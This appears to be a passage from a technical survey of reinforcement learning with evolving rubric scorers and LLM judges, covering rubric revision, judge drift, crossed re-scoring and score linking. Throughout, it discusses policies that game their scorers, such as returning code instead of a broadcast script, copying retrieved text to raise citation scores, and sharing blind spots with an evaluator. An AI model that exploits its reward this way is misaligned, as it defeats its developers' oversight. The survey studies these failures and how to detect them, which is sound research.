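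Because the preference loss is unaffected by adding a constant to every reward, retraining can also shift the whole reward curve arbitrarily, and it may change the scale of the scores. GRPO cancels a change of scale by dividing by the group's standard deviation. In an algorithm without that step, doubling every reward has the same effect on which responses the policy learns to favor as halving the KL penalty.

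Rubric-based systems can update much more often, because a language model writes the new criteria and nobody has to wait for annotators.

### Writing criteria from the policy's current responses

Rezaei and colleagues' method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria at every step to a rubric that people wrote beforehand:

1. The current policy and a *control* policy each write eight responses to a prompt. The control is either the model as it stood before reinforcement learning or the policy from the previous step.
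2. An extractor model, o3-mini, compares the responses in eight pairs. It lists differences that the rubric does not yet cover and turns them into weighted criteria.
3. The extractor merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the current policy's responses on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

The extractor looks for differences at every step, not in response to a diagnosis, and it may return an empty list. The criteria it adds to the fixed, human-written ones last for a single step, after which it starts a new list from scratch.

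Rezaei and colleagues justify the additions with a bound. If the true reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria and the rubric contains only some of them, then

$$\|g_U - g_R\|_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

where $g_U$ is the policy update under the true reward, $g_R$ is the update under the rubric, and $\|w_I\|_1$ is the total absolute weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion with its correct weight lowers the bound. A spurious criterion of weight $v$ can raise it by up to $|v|$, so the argument holds only as far as the extractor finds criteria that matter. In their own tests with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the method beat fixed rubrics by up to 8 percentage points.

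*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 reads search results for most prompts and writes criteria that apply throughout the run. At each step, it reads all the policy's responses to a prompt, including what the policy found in its searches, and proposes more criteria. Some of these reward newly found facts or other strengths, and others penalise bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to raise the citation score.

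To stop the list of criteria from growing without limit, DR Tulu's training program deletes any added criterion on which all responses score the same. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps a fixed number with the highest.

As a side effect, this ranking favours yes-or-no criteria that about half the responses meet. If a share $p$ of responses meet a criterion, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest when $p$ is one half. In a group of eight, a criterion that four responses meet therefore ranks above one that a single response fails for fabricating a citation (standard deviations of 0.50 and 0.33). If all eight responses use the same trick, the criterion that penalises it has a standard deviation of zero and is dropped. The permanent criteria are exempt from the ranking, so they are the main protection against losing an important check.

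DR Tulu's average score on four research benchmarks rose from 53.9 before reinforcement learning to 65.6 after it. That comparison covers the whole training stage, so it does not isolate the effect of the evolving criteria.

### Training the rubric writer together with the policy

In OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu, the model that writes the criteria does not itself learn. EvoRubrics trains it alongside the policy. Both use the same base model, with a separate small set of trainable weights for each role. For every prompt, one step runs as follows:

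1. The policy writes four answers, and the rubric generator writes four complete rubrics.
2. A fixed judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer against every rubric.
3. Each answer's reward is its average score over the four rubrics.
4. Each rubric's reward is the average of four measures: how far it spreads the answers' scores, how much its criteria differ from one another, how closely it resembles a rubric that physicians wrote for the prompt, and how much the answers improve by the physicians' rubric when the policy revises them with its help.
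5. GRPO updates the policy and the generator.

This method trains a policy jointly with one part of its scorer, the generator. The generator's weights change at every step, while the judge and the physicians' rubrics stay fixed. As the answers improve and their scores bunch together, the measure of score spread rewards the generator for finding finer distinctions between answers.

Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on 4,000 medical conversations, using a rubric generator that was updated during training. The policy scored 20.8 on 1,000 hard cases, compared with 15.8 for a policy trained directly on the physicians' rubrics and 13.0 for the model both started from. The researchers ran each experiment once, and the training judge also graded the tests. A frozen generator gave worse results than an updated one but still beat the physicians' fixed rubrics, so part of the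 advantage comes from having a model write the rubrics.

### Comparing the best response with a reference answer

CARE compares the policy's highest-scoring response with a reference answer, then changes the rubric. It uses the highest-scoring response because a scorer's errors do the most harm among the responses it scores highest.

GPT-4.1 writes the reference answers before training, with each prompt's rubric in view. Two other models check them, and the developers keep only answers that both accept. (A human audit of 200 retained answers found one that failed.) During training, a judge compares the top response with the reference answer and takes one of two actions:

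- **Repair.** If the response met a criterion by a trick, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition. A response that breaks a prohibition gets zero reward, whatever else it does well.
- **Sharpen.** If the judge finds no trick, it turns the most important difference in quality into a new or stricter criterion. The difference may favour either answer, so the reference is not a ceiling.

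One user asked for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only that the output be a script. The policy returned Python code. After comparing the code with the reference answer, the judge added a requirement that the script be for a broadcast and not a computer program.

CARE runs at every step, but each step covers only 96 of about 9,000 prompts. Each prompt recurs about every 94 steps, so a 300-step run revises each rubric about three times. Li and colleagues attribute dips in the training reward around steps 100 and 200 to this cycle, because the policy is then scored with the stricter rubrics from the previous pass.

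Their main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The test scores below come from Arena-Hard-2.0, a set of difficult open-ended requests, and InfoBench, which tests instruction following.

| Training of the 7B base model | Arena-Hard-2.0 | InfoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 74.8 |
| Imitation of the reference answers | 1.3 | 82.2 |
| Fixed rubrics | 2.0 | 81.2 |
| Fixed rubrics plus two general rules against tricks | 2.4 | 82.0 |
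| OnlineRubrics | 3.2 | 79.0 |
| CARE | 10.7 | 83.9 |
| CARE, repair only | 5.3 | 82.9 |
| CARE, sharpen only | 9.3 | 81.1 |
| CARE, repair only, without the zero-reward rule | 3.4 | 80.8 |
| CARE, repair only, without reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 |

Sharpening alone accounts for most of the gain on Arena-Hard. With fixed rubrics, the policy's win rate against the reference answers peaked at about step 100. With sharpening alone, it peaked around step 200 and then fell. With repair alone, it stayed steadier but levelled off lower. Only the full method was still improving at step 300.

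Repairing the rubrics without a reference answer led to worse results on InfoBench than leaving them unchanged. An audit suggests this was because the judge identified exploitation less accurately without a reference answer. Two stronger models both agreed with 95.2% of its findings of exploitation when it had one, but with only 65.3% when it didn't. The accuracy of these findings matters because the zero-reward rule enforces mistaken prohibitions as strictly as sound ones.

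CARE had an advantage over OnlineRubrics because it used reference answers from a much stronger model. The imitation result is evidence against the policy having simply copied them. The policy also improved on a measure that did not involve the reference answers. Its win rate against Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode rose from 16% at the start to 69% at step 300. Three training runs with different random seeds all ended with a 45% win rate against the reference answers. Each training step took 41% longer than with fixed rubrics.

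### Testing an update before using it

A scorer can fail even when its criteria are sound. For instance, if the scores are averaged, a response with invented statistics can make up for failing a criterion about evidence with high scores on other criteria. EvoRS can therefore change the criteria, how the judge scores each one, and how the program combines the scores.

The scorer can change only at reviews, which take place every five steps. A designer model, GPT-5.4, reads recent responses with the scores behind each reward and looks for the main fault. If it finds one, it proposes several alternative scorers. The training program scores the same saved responses with the current scorer and every alternative. An alternative is eligible only if, among other conditions, it runs without errors, does not worsen any of six reliability measures by 0.05 or more, and still produces a spread of scores.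 The system adopts the alternative that best corrects the fault without disturbing good cases, or keeps the current scorer if none is better.

At step 25 of a writing run, for example, the designer noticed that answers resembled templates and that scores within groups did not differ much. The winning alternative made three criteria stricter and added explicit penalties for placeholders and unsupported detail. On 48 saved responses, it raised the standard deviation of the scores from 0.067 to 0.073.

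Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 120 steps on writing and, separately, on role-play. One baseline used a fixed rubric for the whole task, and another used fixed rubrics for each prompt. Two other baselines adapted their criteria during training, one by DR Tulu's method. Qwen3.5-27B applied the rubrics in every condition, and three other models graded the final policies.

| Scorer during training | Writing | Role-play |
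|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed rubric for the task | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Fixed rubrics for each prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| DR Tulu's method | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |
| EvoRS, criteria only | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| EvoRS's final scorer, used from the first step | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| EvoRS, every proposed update accepted | 56.8 | 63.9 |

The run that used the final scorer, from step 120, throughout training is the most direct test of whether updating the scorer helps. If EvoRS had succeeded only because it ended with a better rubric, that run should have done as well as the original, but in role-play it scored five points lower. The final scorer may have been too strict for the early policy, or it may have corrected faults specific to the first run while the second policy developed others.

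Most of the evidence for EvoRS's advantage comes from role-play, since in writing it led the best fixed rubric by less than half a point. EvoRS also reduced exploitation. A blind audit looked for exploitation patterns that the designer had never seen listed. In writing, their rate fell from 7.7% before training to 6.5% with EvoRS, but rose to 13.8% with the fixed task rubric.

### Objections and safeguards

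A rubric can separate answers on the wrong features. EvoRubrics rewards its generator partly for the standard deviation of the scores, and DR Tulu selects criteria by it, but standard deviation doesn't depend on which answers score higher. Replacing every score $S$ with $1-S$ would reverse the order of the answers and leave the standard deviation unchanged.

Ding and colleagues print a rubric that penalises useful advice. The user asked for warning signs of a dangerous throat swelling. One criterion, "Provides clear instructions on when to seek emergency care immediately", carries −6 points, and another gives −7 for listing specific medical signs. The positive criteria add up to 32 points, so an answer that did both would lose 13/32, or 0.41, of its normalised score. To prevent such errors, the generator is rewarded for writing rubrics that resemble the physicians' rubrics and that help the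 policy improve by the physicians' standard. Averaging over four rubrics also reduces the effect of one bad rubric.

Higher reward variance within prompts does not guarantee a better policy. In EvoRS's role-play training runs, one of the two adaptive baselines had more than twice EvoRS's variance (0.0137 against 0.0063), yet both baselines ended below the untrained policy. EvoRS guards against useless variance by replaying each proposed scorer on good responses as well as faulty ones. Its scores also agreed with blind preference rankings more than the other methods' scores did at most checkpoints. OnlineRubrics relies on instructing its extractor to look for differences between helpful responses and those that game the scorer.

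The limewater example shows how a policy and its evaluator could come to share a mistake. The remark that only carbon dioxide turns limewater milky is false, because sulphur dioxide does too. If an extractor treated the remark as a useful insight, it would write a criterion rewarding it, and the policy would learn to include it. If the control were the previous step's policy, both responses in each pair would soon contain the remark, and comparing them would no longer expose it. Using the original model as the control would at least keep the difference visible.

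Wang and colleagues call this process *co-adaptation*. They hypothesise that policies and evaluators that change together often stabilise shared blind spots instead of removing them. Ding and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in their own system, where the policy and generator share a base model and may share its biases.

The usual safeguard is to use information that the policy did not produce. DR Tulu uses web documents, CARE uses reference answers that two models from other developers have checked, and EvoRubrics uses a judge from a different model family. These sources can be wrong too. CARE's judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted two thirds of the empty answers in Zhao and colleagues' tests, although those tests used a different prompt.

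Ding and colleagues also trained a version without the physicians' rubrics. They rewarded its rubric generator for spread, variety, and how much revision improved answers, as scored by the generator's own rubric. The last measure is circular, because a criterion that is easy to satisfy superficially produces a large improvement. DeepSeek-V3.2 still applied the rubrics, so even this version had some outside supervision.

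| 4B policy | Hard medical cases | Second medical test | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point for reinforcement learning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 7.5 | 38.8 |
| Fixed physicians' rubrics | 15.8 | 11.4 | 6.0 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics without physicians' rubrics | 18.9 | 11.3 | 6.6 | 34.5 |
| EvoRubrics | 20.8 | 16.4 | 7.7 | 53.9 |

The version without physicians' rubrics improved on the kind of case it trained on and got worse on everything else, including general conversation (MT-Bench) and instruction following (FollowBench). This fits the objection, but training directly on the physicians' rubrics led to the same pattern, so missing outside data can't be the whole explanation. The physicians' rubrics helped most when they constrained criteria that kept changing. Each condition was run only once, so this finding is tentative but worth following up.

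OnlineRubrics beat fixed rubrics in its developers' tests, but other teams had mixed results. In CARE's experiments, it did better than fixed rubrics on Arena-Hard and worse on InfoBench. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, it nearly matched the physicians' rubrics with an 8-billion-parameter policy (20.2 against 20.5) but fell far short with a 4-billion-parameter one (5.9 against 15.8). These teams were testing it as a rival to their own methods, and at least one of them changed how it works. Ding and colleagues' version kept adding criteria to a growing pool, which can accumulate contradictions, while the original starts afresh at every step.

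### What to log

Since scorers with the same name can behave differently, the log has to contain enough to reconstruct the one that produced each reward.

| Record | Detail needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer version | An identifier stored with every score | In CARE, prompts change rubrics at different steps, so one version number per step is not enough |
| Rubric text | Every criterion, with its weight and sign | OnlineRubrics discards its added criteria after each step, and only the full text reveals a reversed sign |
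| Judge | Exact model release, prompt and sampling settings | A judge's errors depend on its prompt, and a provider may change the model behind a general name |
| Normalisation | The formula, including clipping, zero-reward rules and any rescaling | Scores can move although the judge's verdicts have not |
| Time of change | The step at which the new version was written and the step at which it first affected a reward | The two can be far apart |

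Normalisation belongs in the log because it affects how much a scorer update changes the score of an identical response. Suppose a response meets criteria worth 8 points out of 10 and scores 0.80. If an update adds a 2-point criterion that the response does not meet, the score drops to 8/12, or 0.67. If the update instead adds a 2-point penalty that the response incurs, the score drops to 6/10, or 0.60, because OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu both divide by the positive weights only.

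The time at which a scorer changes is easy to get wrong. *CARE* gives two accounts of when a revised rubric takes effect. The pseudocode uses it for the policy update in the same step, while the text says it applies when the prompt next comes up, about 94 steps later. The explanation for a dip at step 100 would depend on which account the program followed.

EvoRS comes close to keeping a usable log. Its scorer is a structured file with a version field, and for each response the program records every component's score, the order in which the components ran and the final reward. It also keeps rejected updates, so an auditor can see which faults the designer suspected but did not fix. Developers should also save the responses and the judge's verdict on each criterion, because they can't rescore a response they didn't save.

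## Telling a change in the scorer from a change in the model

If both the policy and the scorer have changed between two steps, the log contains only the old policy's score under the old scorer and the new policy's score under the new one. In *crossed re-scoring*, developers get the other two combinations by scoring saved responses from several checkpoints with several versions of the scorer. They then compare scores that differ only in the policy or only in the scorer.

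### The procedure

1. Before training, set aside a few hundred prompts that the run will not train on.
2. At each checkpoint, have the policy answer all of them, and save the responses. The prompts must stay the same, because the average in a training log also depends on which prompts each batch happened to contain.
3. Choose an *anchor set* from the saved responses. This is a fixed set that the developers score again whenever the scorer may have changed.
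4. Keep every scorer version runnable as well as logged.
5. Score the anchor set after every planned change, and at regular intervals in case of an unplanned one.
6. If the anchor scores move, fill in a table with a row for each checkpoint and a column for each scorer version.

Scoring 200 responses from each of five checkpoints with four scorer versions takes 4,000 judge calls, less than 3% of the scoring in a run with 153,600 responses.

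The anchor set should contain good, bad and ordinary responses to the kind of task in the run. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of several judges on proposals for machine-learning research, using 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones as anchors. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, but 0.73 stricter on the larger pool. The anchors overstated the gap between Gemma 4 and Gemma 3, which was 0.30 on the anchors and only 0.11 on the pool. Anchors are therefore better for detecting that a scorer has changed than for measuring the size of the change.

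Anchors from step 0 can also miss a change in the scorer. If a new criterion penalises a phrase that only later checkpoints write, the scores of the early responses won't change. Developers should add responses from each new checkpoint to the anchor set and keep the old ones.

### Splitting a logged change in two

Suppose the developers replace the scorer between checkpoints A and B, and crossed re-scoring gives these averages:

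| | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Checkpoint B | 0.74 | 0.58 |

B scores higher than A under both scorers, by 0.12 under the old one and 0.13 under the new one. The policy appears to have got worse in the log, which has 0.62 for A and 0.58 for B, because those two scores came from different scorers.

Write $M(A,\text{old})$ for A's average score under the old scorer, and so on. Adding and subtracting $M(B,\text{old})$ splits the logged change into a policy part and a scorer part:

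$$M(B,\text{new}) - M(A,\text{old}) = \underbrace{M(B,\text{old}) - M(A,\text{old})}_{\text{policy: } +0.12} + \underbrace{M(B,\text{new}) - M(B,\text{old})}_{\text{scorer: } -0.16}$$

Adding and subtracting $M(A,\text{new})$ instead gives a different split of the same −0.04:

$$M(B,\text{new}) - M(A,\text{old}) = \underbrace{M(B,\text{new}) - M(A,\text{new})}_{\text{policy: } +0.13} + \underbrace{M(A,\text{new}) - M(A,\text{old})}_{\text{scorer: } -0.17}$$

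The two policy parts differ by the *interaction*, which measures how much the effect of changing the scorer depends on whose responses it scores:

$$I = M(B,\text{new}) - M(B,\text{old}) - M(A,\text{new}) + M(A,\text{old}) = 0.01$$

Neither order of subtraction is more correct than the other. With an interaction of 0.01, the choice hardly matters.

If the new scorer gives A 0.60 instead of 0.45, the log is unchanged, but B beats A by 0.12 under the old scorer and loses by 0.02 under the new one. Averaging these two differences would give a gain of 0.05, which matches neither scorer's result, so it is better to report both. B may have lost credit because the scorer update closed a loophole that B had learned to use and A had not, or because the new criteria wrongly penalise something B does better. To find out which, someone has to read the responses that lost the most credit.

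An interaction between scorer and model can also come from the scale alone. *When Rubrics Fail* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues, 2026) used two judges to grade an image model before and after reinforcement learning with the paper's preferred reward. The model's rubric score rose from 0.811 to 0.883 under GPT-5, and from 0.087 to 0.110 under the much stricter Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Both judges prefer the trained model, but the gain is 0.072 under GPT-5 and 0.023 under Qwen. Switching from GPT-5 to Qwen during the run would have made the logged score drop from about 0.8 to 0.1. Counting the prompts on which the trained model beats the original under each scorer avoids the problem, because rescaling the scores doesn't change those counts.

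### Separating a change from sampling noise

A judge can give the same response different scores on two passes, so developers need to score the anchors at least twice with an unchanged scorer. The differences between those passes show how much score variation to expect from noise alone.

Two versions can be compared using $d$, each response's new score minus its old score. With $n$ responses to different prompts, the standard error of the average $d$ is $\text{sd}(d)/\sqrt{n}$. If $d$ has a standard deviation of 0.20 across 200 anchors, the standard error is 0.014, and the scorer part of −0.17 is about twelve times as large. The interaction compares two such averages, so its standard error is about 0.02, and the 0.01 in the first table could easily be noise. Responses to the same prompt tend to share its difficulty, so their differences should first be averaged within the prompt.

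Average scores can hide a change in ranking. Zhang and Yang had each judge score the same proposals twice and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between repeat passes by the same version, τ ranged from 0.68 to 0.82, except for Mistral Small 3.1, where it was 0.34. Agreement between versions was lower in every pair, at 0.61 for Qwen, 0.51 for Gemma and 0.18 for Mistral. When Mistral Small 3.2 replaced 3.1, 59% of the proposals ranked in the top 30% changed. That was only 14 percentage points more than the turnover between repeat passes, so without a repeat pass the developers would have attributed the whole change to the update, when most of it was ordinary noise.

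### When both versions make the same mistake

B's lead under both versions of the training judge suggests that the policy improved, but a reference judge, a stronger model used only for checking, could still disagree. Suppose it gives A 0.50 and B 0.41. The reference judge has its own scale, so the scores themselves mean little, but it ranks A above B. One possible explanation is that B writes longer and more confident answers, which both versions of the training judge overrate. The reference judge could also be wrong.

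Versions of a scorer often share a base model, and therefore many errors. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) gave one frozen 7-billion-parameter judge two different rubrics and checked its verdicts against the true outcomes of customer-service tasks. The judge wrongly passed 17.3% of failed attempts with a generic rubric and 11.5% with a rubric fitted to labelled examples. The difference was three attempts, which implies nine wrong passes with the generic rubric and six with the fitted one. All six also passed under the generic rubric, so comparing the two rubrics' verdicts would have exposed only three of the nine errors.

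Crossed re-scoring can therefore establish that a fall in the log came from the scorer. It cannot establish that B's answers are better.

### RARE: re-scoring and branching in a real run

*RARE* trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write scripts for three types of video. The model writes eight scripts per request, and Qwen3.7-Plus judges them. In the most successful version, GPT-5.4 replaces criteria on which all eight scripts get full marks with criteria aimed at flaws in some of them. The judge then rescores the same eight scripts before the policy learns from them. Each rubric keeps its number of criteria and its maximum score, so changes in normalisation can't affect the reward.

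*RARE* also tracked when all eight scripts first received full marks on each initial criterion. The cumulative share of criteria that had reached this point grew throughout training. A cumulative share can't fall, so growth alone doesn't show that the policy changed, but this share grew faster late in training, which suggests that it did. The run went through its requests twice, and an unchanged policy should have added fewer criteria on the second pass because the easiest ones had already been counted.

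The judge scored the same scripts before and after each criterion was replaced, so the immediate difference in scores measures the effect of changing the scorer. Across 3,336 revisions, the average score on the affected criteria fell from 1.00 to 0.82. If one of six equally weighted criteria changes this way, the total reward drops by 0.03 with no change in the policy. In a fifth of the revisions, all eight scripts also got full marks on the replacement criteria.

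A later test produced a full crossed table covering 940 revisions to the criteria made during the first pass. The policy wrote eight new scripts per request at the end of that pass and eight more at the end of training. The judge scored both sets on the old criteria and on their replacements.

| New scripts written at | Old criteria | Replacement criteria |
|---|---|---|
| End of first pass | 0.943 | 0.906 |
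| End of training | 0.957 | 0.931 |

The policy improved by 0.014 on the old criteria and by 0.025 on the replacements, but a log that switched to the replacements between the two checkpoints would have shown a fall from 0.943 to 0.931. The table also shows that the policy kept meeting the old requirements after they were removed from its reward, which addresses a common worry about replacing criteria.

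The old criteria averaged 1.000 on the scripts that triggered the revisions and 0.943 on new scripts, but much of this drop may be a selection effect. *RARE* retires a criterion when all eight scripts in a group get full marks, and some groups did so by luck. The average would probably have dropped on a new sample even if the policy had not changed.

Re-scoring measures how a new scorer grades existing responses, but not what a policy will learn from it. To measure that, *RARE* trained pairs of branches from the same checkpoint, using a variant of its method in which all requests for one type of video share a rubric. At the first accepted revision for each type, one branch kept the old rubric and the other switched to the revised one. Both started with the same weights, optimiser state, random state and data order, and trained for 20 more steps. Every five steps, GPT-5.4 graded their scripts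 on twelve fixed measures worth 100 points in total.

The branch with the revised rubric led by 0.12 points after 5 steps and by 0.79 after 20, averaged over the three types of video, and finished ahead in all three. The design is sound because the branches differed only in their rubric, but the result is small and rests on one pair per type. If the rubric made no difference, the revised branch would win all three comparisons by chance one time in eight. Extra branches with the old rubric and different random seeds would have shown how far runs diverge without a rubric change. GPT-5.4 also wrote the revisions, so it may favour scripts that follow them.

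The full training runs are stronger evidence that the revisions helped. Over four random seeds, replacing saturated criteria request by request raised the final score from 71.98 to 75.80, and revising the shared rubrics raised it from 72.81 to 73.89. In a blind comparison of 60 pairs of scripts, most human raters preferred the request-by-request version in 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric version in 13.

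The shared-rubric variant guards against large jumps in the reward. Before accepting a revision, the training program scores 12 to 16 recent scripts under the old and new rubrics, and it rejects the revision if their average score changes by more than 0.35. This limit is loose enough to allow the scorer part of −0.17 in the worked example, so anyone reading the reward curve still needs to know where the revisions occurred.

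### A fail rate that fell and rose again

Ikezogwo and colleagues trained an image model for virtual try-on, which takes a photograph of a person and redraws them in a different garment. For one of the rewards they compared, GPT-5-mini wrote a rubric for each pair of person and garment, then marked every image as passing or failing each criterion.

The share of failed criteria was 11% in the first five steps, 3% around step 40, 15% around step 60 and 19% at the end of the run. Ikezogwo and colleagues conclude that the same judge gave different verdicts on outputs of similar quality, and that the reward was "non-stationary rather than merely noisy". Non-stationary here means that the same image gets different scores at different times.

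Their own measurements cast doubt on the claim of similar quality. They had GPT-5 count the errors in each model's images, giving more weight to serious ones. Before reinforcement learning, the weighted count was between 5.49 and 6.02, depending on the type of garment photograph. For the rubric-trained model, it was 5.06 at step 40 and between 5.53 and 5.60 at step 60. The images improved and then got worse, so an unchanged judge would fail fewer of them at first and then more.

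Worse images may not explain the whole rise in the fail rate. By step 60 the fail rate was higher than at the start, while the error count was about the same or lower. GPT-5 is also related to the training judge, so the two may share errors. There is no error count for the end of the run, when the fail rate reached 19%.

The choice of prompts could explain some of the rest. With three prompts per step, a five-step window covers about 15 pairs of person and garment. The judge model stayed the same, but each pair had its own rubric, and the rubric is part of the scorer. In one rubric that Ikezogwo and colleagues examined, 19 of the 37 criteria were general checks that every image passed. A window with fewer of these easy criteria would have a higher fail rate even if the images were equally good.

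Re-scoring saved outputs would have separated these explanations:

| Test | What the result would mean |
|---|---|
| Grade the saved step-40 images again with their original rubrics | A fail rate well above 3% would mean that the judge had changed or was unstable |
| Generate images for one fixed set of pairs at every checkpoint, and grade them with one fixed set of rubrics | If the fail rate still falls and rises, the images changed. If it stays flat, the mix of pairs and rubrics caused the pattern |
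| Write several rubrics for the same pair and grade the same images with each | The spread shows how much the fail rate depends on which rubric the judge happened to write |
| Ask people to compare images from steps 40 and 60 without knowing which is which | A clear preference for step 40 would refute the claim of similar quality |

Based on the published evidence, the most likely explanation is that the policy got better and then worse. The judge's standards may have shifted instead, but this is unproven.

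### When a provider replaces the judge

Ikezogwo and colleagues warn that a change to a hosted model could silently alter the reward. Developers then can't run the old judge, but if they saved A's responses and scores, they can still score A and B with the new one. In the worked example, they would have A's score from the old judge (0.62) and both scores from the new judge (0.45 for A and 0.58 for B), but not B's score from the old judge (0.74). They can calculate the scorer's effect on A (−0.17) and the policy's gain under the new judge (+0.13), but not the interaction. When a provider announces a replacement in advance, developers should score every saved checkpoint with the old judge before they lose access to it.

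A newer judge can be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. Zhang and Yang found that GPT-5.5 was stricter than its predecessor, while Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each proposal. It still separated good code from bad, so an anchor set drawn from that task would have missed the failure.

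Checking for silent changes requires many tests, and each one is a chance of a false alarm. In Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, a common method that applies a 5% significance test after every new observation raised an alarm in 75% of simulated streams in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative keeps the total risk fixed however often anyone looks. It re-scores one human-labelled anchor at a time and multiplies a running total, which starts at 1, by

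$$1 + \lambda(\tilde q_0 - \tilde g)$$

Here $\tilde g$ is the judge's score minus the human label, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\tilde q_0$ is its average before monitoring began. The stake $\lambda$ may depend only on earlier scores. This version tests for a harsher judge, and a mirror image tests for a more lenient one. If the judge hasn't changed, the expected multiplier is 1, and the total has at most an $\alpha$ probability of ever reaching $1/\alpha$. With five scores per response, two directions and a total false-alarm risk of 10%, the alarm threshold is 100. If the judge becomes harsher by 0.20 on every anchor, $\tilde g$ falls by 0.10. At a stake of 1, the total then grows by 10% per anchor and passes 100 at the 49th anchor.

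The human labels cancel out on average because $\tilde g$ and $\tilde q_0$ both contain them. The judge's earlier scores are therefore enough to detect a change, though labels help in deciding which version of the judge to trust.

Li tested the method by switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07. With 200 anchors and one anchor re-scored after every five responses, the method detected the switch in all 60 streams, typically after about 500 responses. With 50 anchors and one re-scored after every twenty responses, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60. Too few anchors can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. In a test with a larger, artificial shift, only the judge changed, but the sparse set-up attributed the change to the system under evaluation in 48 of 60 streams because the falling scores set off the alarm for the system first.

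Li's method was designed for products in continuous use. A training run can pause to score all its anchors at once, so it can use a simpler rule, which is to divide the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of checks. If a run had 30 independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one false alarm would occur about 79% of the time. Dividing the 5% by 30 keeps the total risk at or below 5%, even if the checks aren't independent.

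### Linking old scores to new ones

Exam boards have a similar problem when they replace one form of a test with another. Psychometricians call their solution *test equating*. In its simplest design, the same people take both forms, and the board works out which scores correspond. Here the responses take the place of the people and the scorer versions the place of the forms. Linear equating matches the averages and standard deviations:

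$$s_{\text{linked}} = \mu_{\text{new}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{old}}}\,(s_{\text{old}} - \mu_{\text{old}})$$

Equipercentile equating drops the straight line and matches each old score with the new score at the same percentile.

Psychometricians use "equating" only for versions of a test that measure the same thing equally reliably. A new judge model with an unchanged rubric may meet that standard, but a rubric with new criteria does not. When the criteria change, plotting the old and new ones separately is clearer, as in the crossed table from *RARE*.

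Equating also requires the link to hold for different groups of people. In a training run, a link fitted on one checkpoint must therefore work on another. In the first version of the worked example, A's scores fell by 0.17. Lowering B's score by the same amount predicts 0.57 under the new scorer, close to the actual 0.58. In the altered version, A's scores fell by only 0.02, and the same method predicts 0.72 for B, which is far too high. A large interaction is a sign that no single shift will link the two scales.

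Zhang and Yang tested linking on real judges, and it worked poorly. They fitted a straight line to 24 anchors and required it to explain at least two thirds of the average shift on other proposals. The line fell short for both Qwen and Gemma. Fitting it to at least 40 proposals from the pool corrected most of Qwen's average shift, but for Gemma the fit still failed in 77% of attempts with 80 proposals. Even a line fitted to the whole pool explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

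Gemma 4 was much stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Such a difference is especially risky in reinforcement learning because the policy is supposed to move from weak answers to strong ones, so a shift in scores estimated on early responses could have the wrong sign by the end of the run.

Before trying to link scores, Zhang and Yang recommend three checks, which need about 200 judge calls:

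| Check, in this order | Warning sign | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new judge still tell the anchors apart? | Over half get the same score, or sound and flawed anchors score almost alike | Don't use it |
| Has the order changed? | The two versions agree less with each other than each does with itself | Score everything again with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Has only the level moved? | More than 10% of responses cross the pass mark | Link the scales using the anchors |

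They set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the exact numbers are provisional. In all three open-weight pairs, the two versions agreed with each other less than a single version agreed with itself on a repeat pass. This includes Qwen, even though they describe its change as mainly a shift in the overall level of scores. The second check may therefore rule out linking for most replacements if it is applied strictly. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, linking reduced disagreement over which proposals passed, from 33% to 19%.

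Linking corrects the reward curve that developers read, but it has little effect on what the policy learns, because a linear link leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. If the new judge ranks the answers differently, the policy will learn from the new ranking regardless of the scale used in the plot.

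## Measuring whether a judge still separates better answers from worse ones

An unchanged scorer can get worse at separating better answers from worse ones for two reasons. First, its scores can saturate. On the EvoRS checklist, for example, Li and colleagues found that the average standard deviation within a group fell from 0.100 at step 0 to 0.050 at step 120. Second, the policy can start to write responses unlike those on which developers trained or checked the scorer. The scores may then stay widely spread while their order gets closer to random. Measures of spread can detect saturation, but detecting a bad ordering requires fresh labels.

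How to repair saturation depends on its cause. The criteria may be too generic to capture the differences between answers, or the scoring method may give different answers similar scores. Li and colleagues tested the first explanation by scoring 128 writing responses on a continuous scale, once with criteria for the whole task and once with criteria for each prompt. The prompt-specific criteria raised the within-group standard deviation of the scores from 0.026 to 0.037 and barely changed the average. The scoring method also matters, since the continuous scorer did not saturate on the responses that saturated the checklist.

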